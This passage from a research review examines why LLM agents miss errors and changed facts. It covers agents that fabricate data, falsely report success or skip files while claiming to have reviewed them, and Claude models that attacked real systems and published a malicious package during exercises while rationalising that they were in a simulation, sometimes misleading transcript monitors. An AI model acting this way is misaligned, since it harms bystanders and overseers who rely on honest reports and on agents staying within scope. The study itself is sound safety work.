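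For partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In the $32,000 example, the code adds up the same incomplete rows the agent received and gets the same total, so the answer passes. The advice during the run doesn't help either, because it starts only after an error, and a shortened result doesn't produce one. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted. To catch the mistake, it would have needed information that the agent had not collected, such as the number of rows in the original table.

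### Evidence already in the context

In other tests, the agent has the evidence it needs, but no error message points to it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice that an action has had no effect. In one case, an agent has to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tries to open the chat with Mark, but the page clearly still shows Mike's chat. The agent assumes that it has switched and sends Mark's password to Mike.

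Zhang and colleagues made such moments repeatable by freezing runs just before the decision and asking each model for its next action. A language-model judge then marked whether the action treated the failed step as a success. The error rate ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two versions of Llama 70B. The average over the 11 models with complete results was 42%, compared with 31% in a separate set of cases where the environment had explicitly reported an earlier error. The two sets contain different tasks, and the judge matched human labels only about 76% of the time, so the difference is only suggestive. The models are also old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

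Agents can find it harder to respond correctly to missing evidence than to contradictory evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on 43 cases in which a record determined whether they should act. When the researchers made the record unavailable, the agents still acted in 46.5–53.5% of completed runs. In nearly all of these runs, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record, though it may have done so only after acting. Withholding the record reduced the rate of action by 37–45 percentage points. In 22 of the cases, the researchers also changed the record to rule out the action, which reduced the rate by 55–70 points.

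An agent that remembers its users can miss a change when a user mentions it only indirectly. Chao and colleagues built 400 such scenarios. In one, a user says they cycle to work, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The researchers then ask the agent three kinds of question: whether the user still cycles to work, how to maintain the bicycle "since" they ride it every day, and how they should commute this week. Only the first question raises the possibility of a change. The best model gave acceptable answers to 55.2% of all questions.

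Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In another scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is supposed to infer that they have moved. A careful assistant might ask whether they were travelling. Every scenario also contains a change, so an assistant that doubted all its memories could score well on the first two kinds of question.

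### Facts that changed after training

An agent with web search can look for recent changes, but only if it suspects something may have changed. *BlindToChange* tests this by asking about the same event in two ways. For example, the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy is closed until October 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and found the closure when asked whether the museum was open, but when asked for a five-day Normandy itinerary, it recommended the museum without checking.

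The benchmark uses people who died or left office between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. One indirect request is for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword to a book. Tony Hoare would be an obvious choice, but he died in March. The researchers kept a request only if the model, with search turned off, recommended the person in all three attempts. If the model then left the person out when it could search, it had probably found out about the death or departure.

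The table gives the percentage of correct responses at high reasoning effort, with each company's own search tool.

| Model | Death, asked directly | Death, not mentioned | Left office, asked directly | Left office, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 96.0 | 85.7 |
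| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 91.0 | 74.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 34.5 | 89.6 | 72.2 |

The median gap between direct and indirect requests was 27.5 points for people who had died, with a maximum of 51.5, and 15.0 points for people who had left office. The researchers suggest that models are more likely to check who holds an office because officeholders change routinely.

To see where the failures came from, they also gave all the models the same search tool and recorded every query. For deaths, in 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, at least 75% of failures came from runs with no search that could have revealed the change. For people who had left office, typically about half of the failures came from runs with no direct search for the change. This happened even though the instructions gave the current date and the model's training cutoff, and told the model to search before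 answering questions that might be time-sensitive.

At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search for 68% of the requests involving a death. At high effort, this fell to 23%. When it searched at least twice, it was right 78–79% of the time, close to the median for the other models. An agent that doesn't search gets the same information whether the person is alive or dead, so it can't detect the change.

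The benchmark credits an agent for leaving out someone who has died but doesn't penalize it for leaving out someone who is still alive. An agent that avoided all elderly candidates would score well on deaths without noticing that anyone had died. Like most of the experiments on language-model agents, the benchmark measures detection but not false alarms.

### What constant checking would cost

In experiments with visible failures, the agent learns from the error message where to look. Without one, it has to decide which of its many assumptions to test, and most of the time it will find nothing wrong.

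Asking for more checks may not help. Kraishan instructed one pair of models to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected. Their detection rate for wrong values was 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

More reasoning can help, but it uses more computation. With the common search tool in *BlindToChange*, GPT-5.4's accuracy on indirect requests involving a death rose from 35.5% at low effort to 94.5% at high effort, where it made a median of 16 searches per request. Agents also check less when their budget is limited. *Experience Rot* cites an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited an outdated memory and had six actions. They rarely looked up the source of the memory when they could spend two of these actions on checks, but did so in 88.7% of cases when they could spend four.

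An agent that confirmed everything would quickly exceed most step limits. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents took roughly 11 steps per run and were limited to 20, so a second call to confirm each step would have raised the total to about 22. For recommendations, the number of checks grows even faster. Five candidates with four assumptions each require 20 checks, and each candidate who fails a check has to be replaced by another with four more assumptions. The agent also has to identify these assumptions first, and some are unstated, such as the assumption that a recommended speaker is alive.

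*BlindToChange* therefore recommends selective checks, based on how likely an assumption is to be out of date and how much the answer depends on it. A simple version of this rule is to make a check when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the assumption is false, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is the loss from acting on the false assumption, and c is the time or other resources the check uses. Suppose 1 in 200 candidates has died since training, a search would always reveal it, and a bad recommendation wastes an hour of the user's time. The expected saving is 18 seconds per candidate, so a five-second search is worthwhile even though the person is nearly always alive.

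The choice of check also matters. If a tool keeps returning half the rows, rereading the table has a d of almost zero, however little effort it takes, while an independent row count could have a d close to 1.

An agent can apply this rule only to assumptions it thinks of. *BlindToChange* gives the example of a user who asks where to go on safari next month. A drought has driven the animals away from a well-known reserve that is still open. An agent that checks only whether the reserve is open will correctly find that it is, and still recommend a poor choice. It is easy to infer from news of a drought that there will be fewer animals to see, but much harder to start from a request for a safari and think of every condition that could spoil it.

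## What the records of failed runs show

When experimenters plant a change, they know what is wrong and when it started. Agents also go wrong when nobody interferes, and then someone has to read the record of the run to find out where. These records include kinds of error that no experimenter thought to plant, but it is harder to estimate from them how often agents notice their errors.

### Waiting 81 turns for a reply

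*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. Instead of looking Alex up in the company chat directory, the agent, which was logged in as an administrator, opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

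The agent falsely believed that it had asked Alex. Two of its observations contained evidence against this, but it never reacted to them. The lack of a reply was also evidence, though weak at first, because a busy colleague might take a while to answer. If Alex had received the question and had a 5% chance of replying on any turn, the chance of 81 turns without a reply would be under 2%. A limit on how long the agent could wait would have stopped it much earlier, but would not have shown it that it had asked the wrong person.

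### Unused evidence in 95 failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues then studied 95 other runs, all failures, from public collections. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, in which language-model agents with different roles pass work to one another. Two of these systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, produced 88 of the runs. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of specialists for each task.

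A separate copy of the language model Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form recording where the error began, whether anything contradicted it, whether anyone flagged a problem and what happened next. The origin was defined as the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. In the 88 runs from the two main systems, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the origins were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as stating the result of a lookup that never took place, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped.

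| | Runs | Share of all 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 | 72% |
| – an agent acted on it | 7 | 7% |
| – an agent acknowledged it but carried on | 19 | 20% |
| – an agent received it and no agent mentioned it | 41 | 43% |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation | 29 | 31% |
| A response fully removed the false state | 0 | 0% |

The three outcomes account for 67 of the 68 runs, and the paper doesn't say what happened to the evidence in the remaining run. In 32 of the 68, the evidence was already available when the agent made the error. In one of the runs where an agent acknowledged the evidence, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In the 27 runs without contradicting evidence, an agent could have discovered the error only by looking for more information.

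The erring agent or its orchestrator raised the flag in 17 of the 29 flagged runs, or 18% of all 95. Tools and verifiers raised it in nine, and other agents in three. Agents acted on the evidence in fewer runs than were flagged, probably because a flag can concern only a symptom. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a record of progress and can detect that the agents are looping, but it typically didn't notice that its own picture of the task was wrong. Its new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

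There was some kind of response in 34 runs, and four of these responses removed part of the false state. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

### What failed runs leave out

Singh and colleagues found that two models recognised about 80% of planted changes, whereas only 31% of the failed runs here contain a flag. Studying only failures could explain much of the gap. Suppose an agent starts 100 runs with a false belief, notices the error in 60, and completes the task in 50 of those 60. Of the 50 failed runs, the agent noticed the error in 10 but could not recover, and never noticed it in the other 40. Someone who read only the failures would find that the agent noticed in 20% of runs,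 when the true figure is 60%.

Selection matters even more for the finding that no response removed the false state. The form recorded the error that led to the failure, so it would normally leave out an error that the agents had fully repaired. The agents did repair some errors. The Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs came with human labels for the decisive mistake, and in 11 of them Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the human had. Wang, Wen and colleagues checked these 11 by hand and found that in most of them, the human had labelled an error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure.

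Some agents also lost the chance to recover. In 55% of the Magentic-One runs in the study, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which ended the run. The program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the selection problem by including successful runs. It covers 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on terminal tasks by seven models from GPT-5's generation or earlier. A language model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every failed run and settled its labels. Errors were common in both groups, and in 71% of the successful runs the agent had recovered from at least one.

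Visible signs of error were also about equally common, appearing in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But the agent responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successes and 37% of the failures. The 92% must refer only to runs that had a sign, since it exceeds 74%. On that reading, agents responded in about 56% of all runs with a sign, so looking only at failed runs would greatly understate how often agents respond.

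The gap between 92% and 37% comes partly from how Zhao and colleagues counted responses. They counted a response only if it came before the run was beyond rescue, which they defined as the point after which no correct recovery followed. In the failed runs, this point came at a median of step 12, and the first visible sign at a median of step 16. Many agents therefore saw the first sign too late for a response to count.

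In one failed run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything. The agent took the empty output for success and built the whole site in the wrong folder. No error appeared until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

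### Recovery after the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also included solved tasks among its 2,518 runs, which covered programming, terminal work and biological data analysis. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, which guards against hindsight bias. They agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake and on which step was the first mistake.

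After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. Language models that read the later reasoning judged that the agents never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5% of runs and did so at some point in the other 61.5%. That is about twice the share of flagged runs in the failures-only study. The agents, tasks and definitions also differ between the studies, so leaving out successful runs may not explain the whole difference.

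Agents usually acknowledged a mistake only after an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven. This is the closest figure in these records to a rate of unprompted noticing, though the first mistake in a run could be a poor plan or a badly formed command rather than a false belief.

Agents that noticed their mistakes more often did not always solve more tasks. In programming tasks, agents missed the mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test can expose an error that the agent missed in its reasoning, and a passing test can confirm the repair. The two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty or in the seriousness of the first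 mistakes.

### Evidence that is clearer in hindsight

An annotator who knows that a run failed can search it for the observation that should have warned the agent. The agent saw that observation among many others and didn't know which would matter. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read each complete run before filling in the form, so their 72% may include cases where the evidence was hard to recognise at the time.

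No human checked Claude's judgements about evidence. The best available comparison is on where the error began, which Claude placed within one step of the human-labelled decisive mistake in 59% of 88 runs. The two labels are defined differently, so perfect agreement was not the aim. Agreement on where an error began is also little evidence of whether Claude could judge if a later observation clearly contradicted it.

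Zhao and colleagues measured how much harder it is to judge an unfinished run. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the first part of a run and asked whether the run was already beyond rescue. With just the task's name for context, the model detected 18.2% of the runs that were beyond rescue. When it also had the task's main requirements, it detected 28.8%, and 82% of its alarms were correct. Its false-alarm rate on the early parts of successful runs was only 2–3%.

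For failures that began with a false premise, the requirements raised the monitor's detection rate from 15% to 32%. Deciding that a run is beyond rescue is harder than spotting one observation that contradicts a belief, so these rates can't be used to correct the 72%. But they make it unlikely that all the evidence a reader finds afterwards was obvious at the time.

### How common are undetected changes?

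Wang, Bai and colleagues tried to count the causes of failure on long tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, divides failures into seven categories: environment, instructions, false assumptions, planning, forgotten constraints, accumulated errors and limited memory. A language model sorted 1,995 failed runs from two models into these categories. Its labels closely matched a human annotator's on a pilot set of 40 runs.

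The environment category accounted for 11.3% of failures on web tasks and 17.3% on operating-system tasks, or about 14% of all failures in the collection. It accounted for 32.5% of the Claude model's failures, while planning failures dominated for the GPT model. The paper's text identifies the models as Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, but a figure caption gives older versions.

The category behind these figures combines disturbances, such as a slow page or a robot's gripper slipping, with the agent's failure to detect that its surroundings had changed or that an action had changed nothing. The paper doesn't count those failures separately, so the figures are not rates of undetected change. In one of the paper's examples of an environment failure, the terminal stopped returning output. The agent tried listing the folder, printing its location and finally printing the word "test", which looks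 more like an attempt to diagnose the problem than a failure to notice it.

Unnoticed mismatches also appear in other categories. The database agent's belief that every table had a "created_at" column counts as a false assumption, and treating a failed command as successful can count as an accumulated error. The share of undetected mismatches could therefore be lower or higher than the environment figure.

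Zhao and colleagues' categories are more relevant to this question. In 30.7% of their failed runs, the decisive error was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or its environment, the most common cause they found. Misread output accounted for 4.4%, and continuing despite contradictory evidence for 4.1%. As a decisive error, failing to check a belief was therefore more common than ignoring evidence against it. Wang, Wen and colleagues found ignored evidence far more often, but they looked for it at any point before the failure, whereas Zhao and colleagues recorded only the cause of each run's decisive error.

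### False claims of success

An agent that doesn't know it has failed may report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the actual state of the environment in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. In one run, an airline agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended with a false claim of success. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking that it had. About 6% of all runs ended with a false claim.

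False claims made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Independent checking may explain the low rate, but only one set of tasks allowed it, and that set could differ from the rest in other ways.

In a second set of tasks, involving everyday apps, older models recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had such a record. Advani excluded two agent designs that always recorded success, because their records did not reflect what the agent had concluded.

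Language models were poor at detecting these false claims. Five models read customer-service runs under several sets of instructions, and none had an AUROC above 0.65 for telling false successes from real ones. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks, but this fell to about 0.69 or less when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

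Newer models also misreport work they could have completed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of files that fitted in their context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening one. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, which its own record of its actions contradicted. In another 27.5%, it did not mention the gap.

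A small test of browser agents had a similar result. Two models attempted four simple web tasks 20 times each, and a program checked the final page. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent reported success although the page failed the check, and no agent reported failure in any run. However, when the experimenter cut off a login session halfway through, so that the login page came back, one model reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

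False claims are rarer in ordinary use than these shares of failures might suggest. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely oversold their results in 1.8% of real coding sessions. That figure leaves out milder overselling and is a share of all sessions, including those with no failure to hide, so it is more comparable to Advani's 6% of all runs than to the 36% of failures.

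A false claim also doesn't establish that the agent failed to notice anything. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), for example, an agent whose download tool was unavailable invented the file's contents and reported success. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and in 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer be rescued. Some of these agents may have recognised that their plan had failed and concealed it, while others may have believed what they reported, and the final message reads the same in both cases.

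## Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a group of incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems while their reasoning mostly described those systems as part of an exercise. It is also unclear in these incidents whether the models believed their own false statements. The failures are unusually well documented because Anthropic later questioned the models partway through the recorded runs, replayed the runs with altered evidence and examined the models' activations.

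All of the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, cybersecurity tests in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a hidden piece of data, the flag, on another machine. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The Axios article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* notes in a correction that the models didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were in scope.

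This premise was false from the start, like the belief that the folder was writable. But the agent in the folder example was guessing, while the Claude models relied on what the people who set the task had told them.

### Three ways to misread the evidence

Claude Mythos 5 recognised that the machines built for its exercise were simulated. After about 30 actions it reached the real internet, and it later decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. At action 81 it ran into the site's bot protection and remarked that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it reasoned that publishing on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation after all.

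Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives two of the model's grounds for concluding that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct. The model's idea of the present presumably came from its training data and had gone out of date, so it mistook signs of the real internet for evidence of a simulation.

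From then on, Mythos 5 could explain almost any observation as part of the simulation, because a sufficiently complete simulation would produce the same observations as the real internet. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, tested whether the internet was real. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while searching for it the model reached the internet. It then used about 50,000 tokens on experiments and deliberation, with mixed results. A certificate matched the published fingerprint of the genuine one, but a well-known public storage location was missing, and some replies seemed to arrive too fast for a real network. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed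 replica of the entire internet. It mistook neighbouring systems for other contestants' targets and attacked them. About 600 actions after reaching this conclusion, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

After about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, it correctly described the company's site as a real website with real users, but it wrongly assumed that the company was in scope because the names matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network. The same mistake occurred in four runs of the exercise. A detector that checked only whether the agent knew it was on the real internet would have missed this mistake, because the false belief was about permission.

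In a fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. It raised the possibility that the systems belonged to someone unrelated in only 1%. The model had tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to abandon it didn't work.

Anthropic found these seven runs by searching for harm, first in about 141,000 transcripts and later in 481 million. Like the collections of failed runs, this search leaves out successes, which here are runs where a model recognised the real internet and stopped before doing damage. Anthropic doesn't say how many such runs there were, so the incidents can't show how often models notice the mistake.

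### The same observations out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence by showing each tool output from its run to a separate instance of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The instance judged whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. For comparison, a language model classified what Mythos 5 had written about the outputs during the run. For the internal research model, the comparison covered only the evidence from its long deliberation.

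| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate instances: sign of a real system | 79% | 66% |
| During the run: sign of a real system | 1% | 31% |
| During the run: simulated | 72% | 38% |
| During the run: ambiguous | – | 24% |
| During the run: no position | 27% | 7% |

The top two rows measure slightly different things. The separate instances had to answer a question, while the model in the run mentioned the matter only if it chose to. This difference can't explain the whole gap for Mythos 5. Even if we assume that it would have called an output a sign of a real system whenever it said nothing, the total would be only 28%, far below 79%.

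The internal model's gap is less certain, because the model could call evidence ambiguous in its reasoning, and the separate instances may have had less opportunity to do so. If all the ambiguous and unclassified evidence were counted as real, the 31% would rise to 62%, close to the 66%. Of the evidence it assigned to one side or the other, the model called 45% real, which leaves a gap of about 20 points.

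A more serious objection is that the separate instances hadn't read the prompt. A model with good reason to trust its instructions should interpret an output differently from a model without one. Suppose an output is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. A reader who starts with even odds will put the chance that it is real at 80%, while a reader who is already 99% sure of a simulation because of the prompt will put it at about 4%. Both have reasoned correctly, so a large gap on single outputs can arise without any bias.

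The second reader should not stay at 4%, though. By Bayes' rule, each further independent output of the same strength multiplies the odds by four:

odds of real to simulated after n outputs = (1/99) × 4ⁿ

After five such outputs, the chance that the system is real is 91%, and Mythos 5 received hundreds of outputs. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the outputs are independent, since a single very thorough simulation could explain all of them. That would slow the rise in the odds, but a simulation with working copies of PyPI, payment services and the scanners that watch for new packages is much less plausible at the outset than an ordinary exercise.

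Anthropic also doesn't report a false-alarm rate for this comparison, meaning how often separate instances would call simulated outputs real. A good simulation looks real, so that rate might be high. If it were 75%, the 79% would mean they could barely tell the two apart. Someone could estimate the rate by showing separate instances the outputs from the intended targets, where the internal model spent its first 471 actions and Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800. The answers would need careful interpretation, since a practice target is a real computer set up for a fictional purpose.

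The nearest substitute for the missing false-alarm rate comes from a different experiment, in which Anthropic inserted evidence into Mythos 5's run just before it committed to publishing the package. In 88% of replays where the evidence pointed to a real system, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the target was real. The figure was about 11% with no insertion and close to zero with evidence of a simulation. Mythos 5 could therefore tell strong cues apart even with the prompt and its own earlier reasoning in context. But these cues were deliberately clear, and the figures don't give the false-alarm rate for the outputs it met in the original run.

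### Questions put to the model during the run

Anthropic also cut the Mythos 5 transcript off at many points, added a message from a person asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and recorded the replies. The model had its full context and got the question every time, so this test doesn't mix answers to a direct question with spontaneous remarks.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, around action 70, about 88% of its replies acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. The share dropped to about 60% and stayed there until about action 170, then fell to 15% by action 250. It was close to zero when the package went online, around action 1,400.

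This decline is better evidence of bias than the 79% and 1%. If the model had merely trusted its prompt, it should have started with little doubt that the internet was simulated and become more doubtful as signs of the real internet accumulated. Instead, Mythos 5 lost the considerable doubt it started with, even though separate instances read most of the outputs as real.

The replies also changed abruptly when the program running the model compacted the context, replacing a long transcript with a shorter summary. Acknowledgement fell from between 5% and 25% to almost nothing after the first compaction, and jumped from almost nothing to about 40% after the second. Nothing in the outside world had changed either time, so the model's stated belief seems to have depended heavily on which of its own earlier words remained in its context.

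Other factors had a weaker influence on whether Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm. It did so in 13% of replies immediately after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions, which Anthropic treats as only a faint sign of rationalisation. The rate rose from 13% to 27% when the question included a promise that operators would not read the answer. The phrasing of a question also affected the answers, so none of these percentages directly measures what the model believed.

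When Mythos 5 acknowledged some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, the model retracted this and said its environment was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or limited its actions. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When Anthropic asked why it would proceed at those odds, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new evidence about the target.

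The internal research model was more willing to reconsider. After the model deliberated, a questioner pointed out that it had accepted evidence for a simulation at face value and explained away the rest. It conceded at least some bias in every reply and fully conceded it in 60%, and in 28% it also concluded that its surroundings were real. But the question described the error, so these replies don't establish that the model would have found it alone.

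Opus 4.7 agreed in 89% of replies that its target was a real operating company, and in 75% it said it had authorisation. When asked in a follow-up who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that nobody had. Asked to divide its probability among three explanations, it gave on average 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. A 25% chance of attacking a bystander would justify a check under almost any weighing of risk against effort. Yet when Anthropic replayed key moments without asking the model anything, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

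### Replays with altered evidence

In a resampling experiment, researchers change something in a recorded transcript and have the model continue from that point many times. This measures both what the model says and what it does in response to the change. Anthropic used this method to test what would have stopped each of the three models.

The researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. They added signs of a real or a simulated system, such as certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, signs of a real system changed what the model wrote in its reasoning but didn't measurably change its behaviour. It acted outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant for the exercise, in about 45% of replays from that point, whatever the evidence. From action 58,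 it did so in between 74% and 89% of replays. In one replay, the model noted that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless.

In the stages used for the terminal experiments, Mythos 5 saw the evidence and often recognised it, but didn't change its strategy. Its recognition may also have been shallow. At the end of the replays, the researchers asked it whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17% of replies when given evidence of a real system, compared with 10% with no added evidence and 3% with evidence of a simulation. These figures combine both starting points and have wide margins of error.

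A single line at the start of a tool's output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by the original route in every replay. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. The model could act on the fact that the internet was real when told outright, but it rarely inferred this from the evidence firmly enough to act on it.

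The internal model behaved similarly when Anthropic replayed its run from the point where it had originally stopped. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its original decision to stop was partly luck. When a fictitious company name replaced the real one, it never backed off. Anthropic also tried writing the opening words of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model backed off in 100% of replays when those words asserted that the target was real, in 14% when they were neutral, and in none when they asserted that it was a simulation.

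If each stretch of ten actions independently carried a 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. But Anthropic notes that the decisions to stop or continue may be correlated, in which case a run that gets past the first few could continue indefinitely.

When Anthropic replayed the internal model's deliberation about whether the internet was real, the model again wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. When the replays contained only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model interpreted the evidence correctly and never attacked the targets in question. But it then always began to look for other targets that might be simulated, which could have led it to repeat the mistake.

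For Opus 4.7, evidence of reality was beside the point, and evidence about permission worked.

| Added to the transcript | Replays with any action against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner on the site saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

With the banner, nearly all the remaining actions were read-only. Alerting Opus 4.7 that it was on the real internet would have changed little, because it had already identified the internet as real.

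Another test added a reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the reminder came last in its context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% with one turn between the reminder and the decision, 45% with two, and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

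The reminder covered what the model was allowed to do and didn't describe its surroundings, so the test is more about following instructions than noticing. The intervening turns also appear to come from the original run, in which the model had carried on. Its context therefore included a record of itself ignoring the reminder, and some of the drop may come from continuing that behavior. An agent in an unedited run might do better if it obeyed the reminder at once. Still, the result suggests that a monitor's warning should arrive immediately before the action it is meant to prevent.

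### Readings from the activations

Anthropic used two tools to look for signs in Mythos 5's activations that it had recognised the internet as real without saying so. A natural language autoencoder turns a set of activations into a paragraph of text describing what they represent. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

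The template lens found representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in comparable text. The autoencoder's descriptions treated the environment as real for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 had explicitly called it simulated. At one point the model wrote of a simulated payment page while the autoencoder's description presented it as real.

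These readings are only weak evidence of hidden doubt. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and neither the 19% nor the 79% has a published comparison figure from a run in a true simulation. The autoencoder can also invent things, and its description of a real payment page might reflect how real the page looked rather than a belief about where the model was.

The autoencoder also described some of the models' answers as rationalisations. Anthropic found a stable signal of this kind in 103 (about 4%) of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. But the model was writing an argument for carrying on at that moment, so a description of it "building a justification" may only paraphrase the text.

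The researchers asked the internal model whether it would go ahead if it knew that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said that it would not, but in 210 of these it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. It gave no reliable sign in the comparison group, where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but this means little if the group was small. On this question, the model stopped in at most 15 of the 225 answers. At a rate of 10 in 210, the chance of finding no sign among 15 answers is almost one in two.

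Anthropic ran one of its own monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the recorded incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and tool outputs, it flagged about 50%. On the internal model's run, however, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. Reading an agent's reasoning can therefore help a monitor detect harm that the agent has noticed, but it can also lead the monitor to repeat the agent's mistakes.

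### From operational failure to biased reasoning

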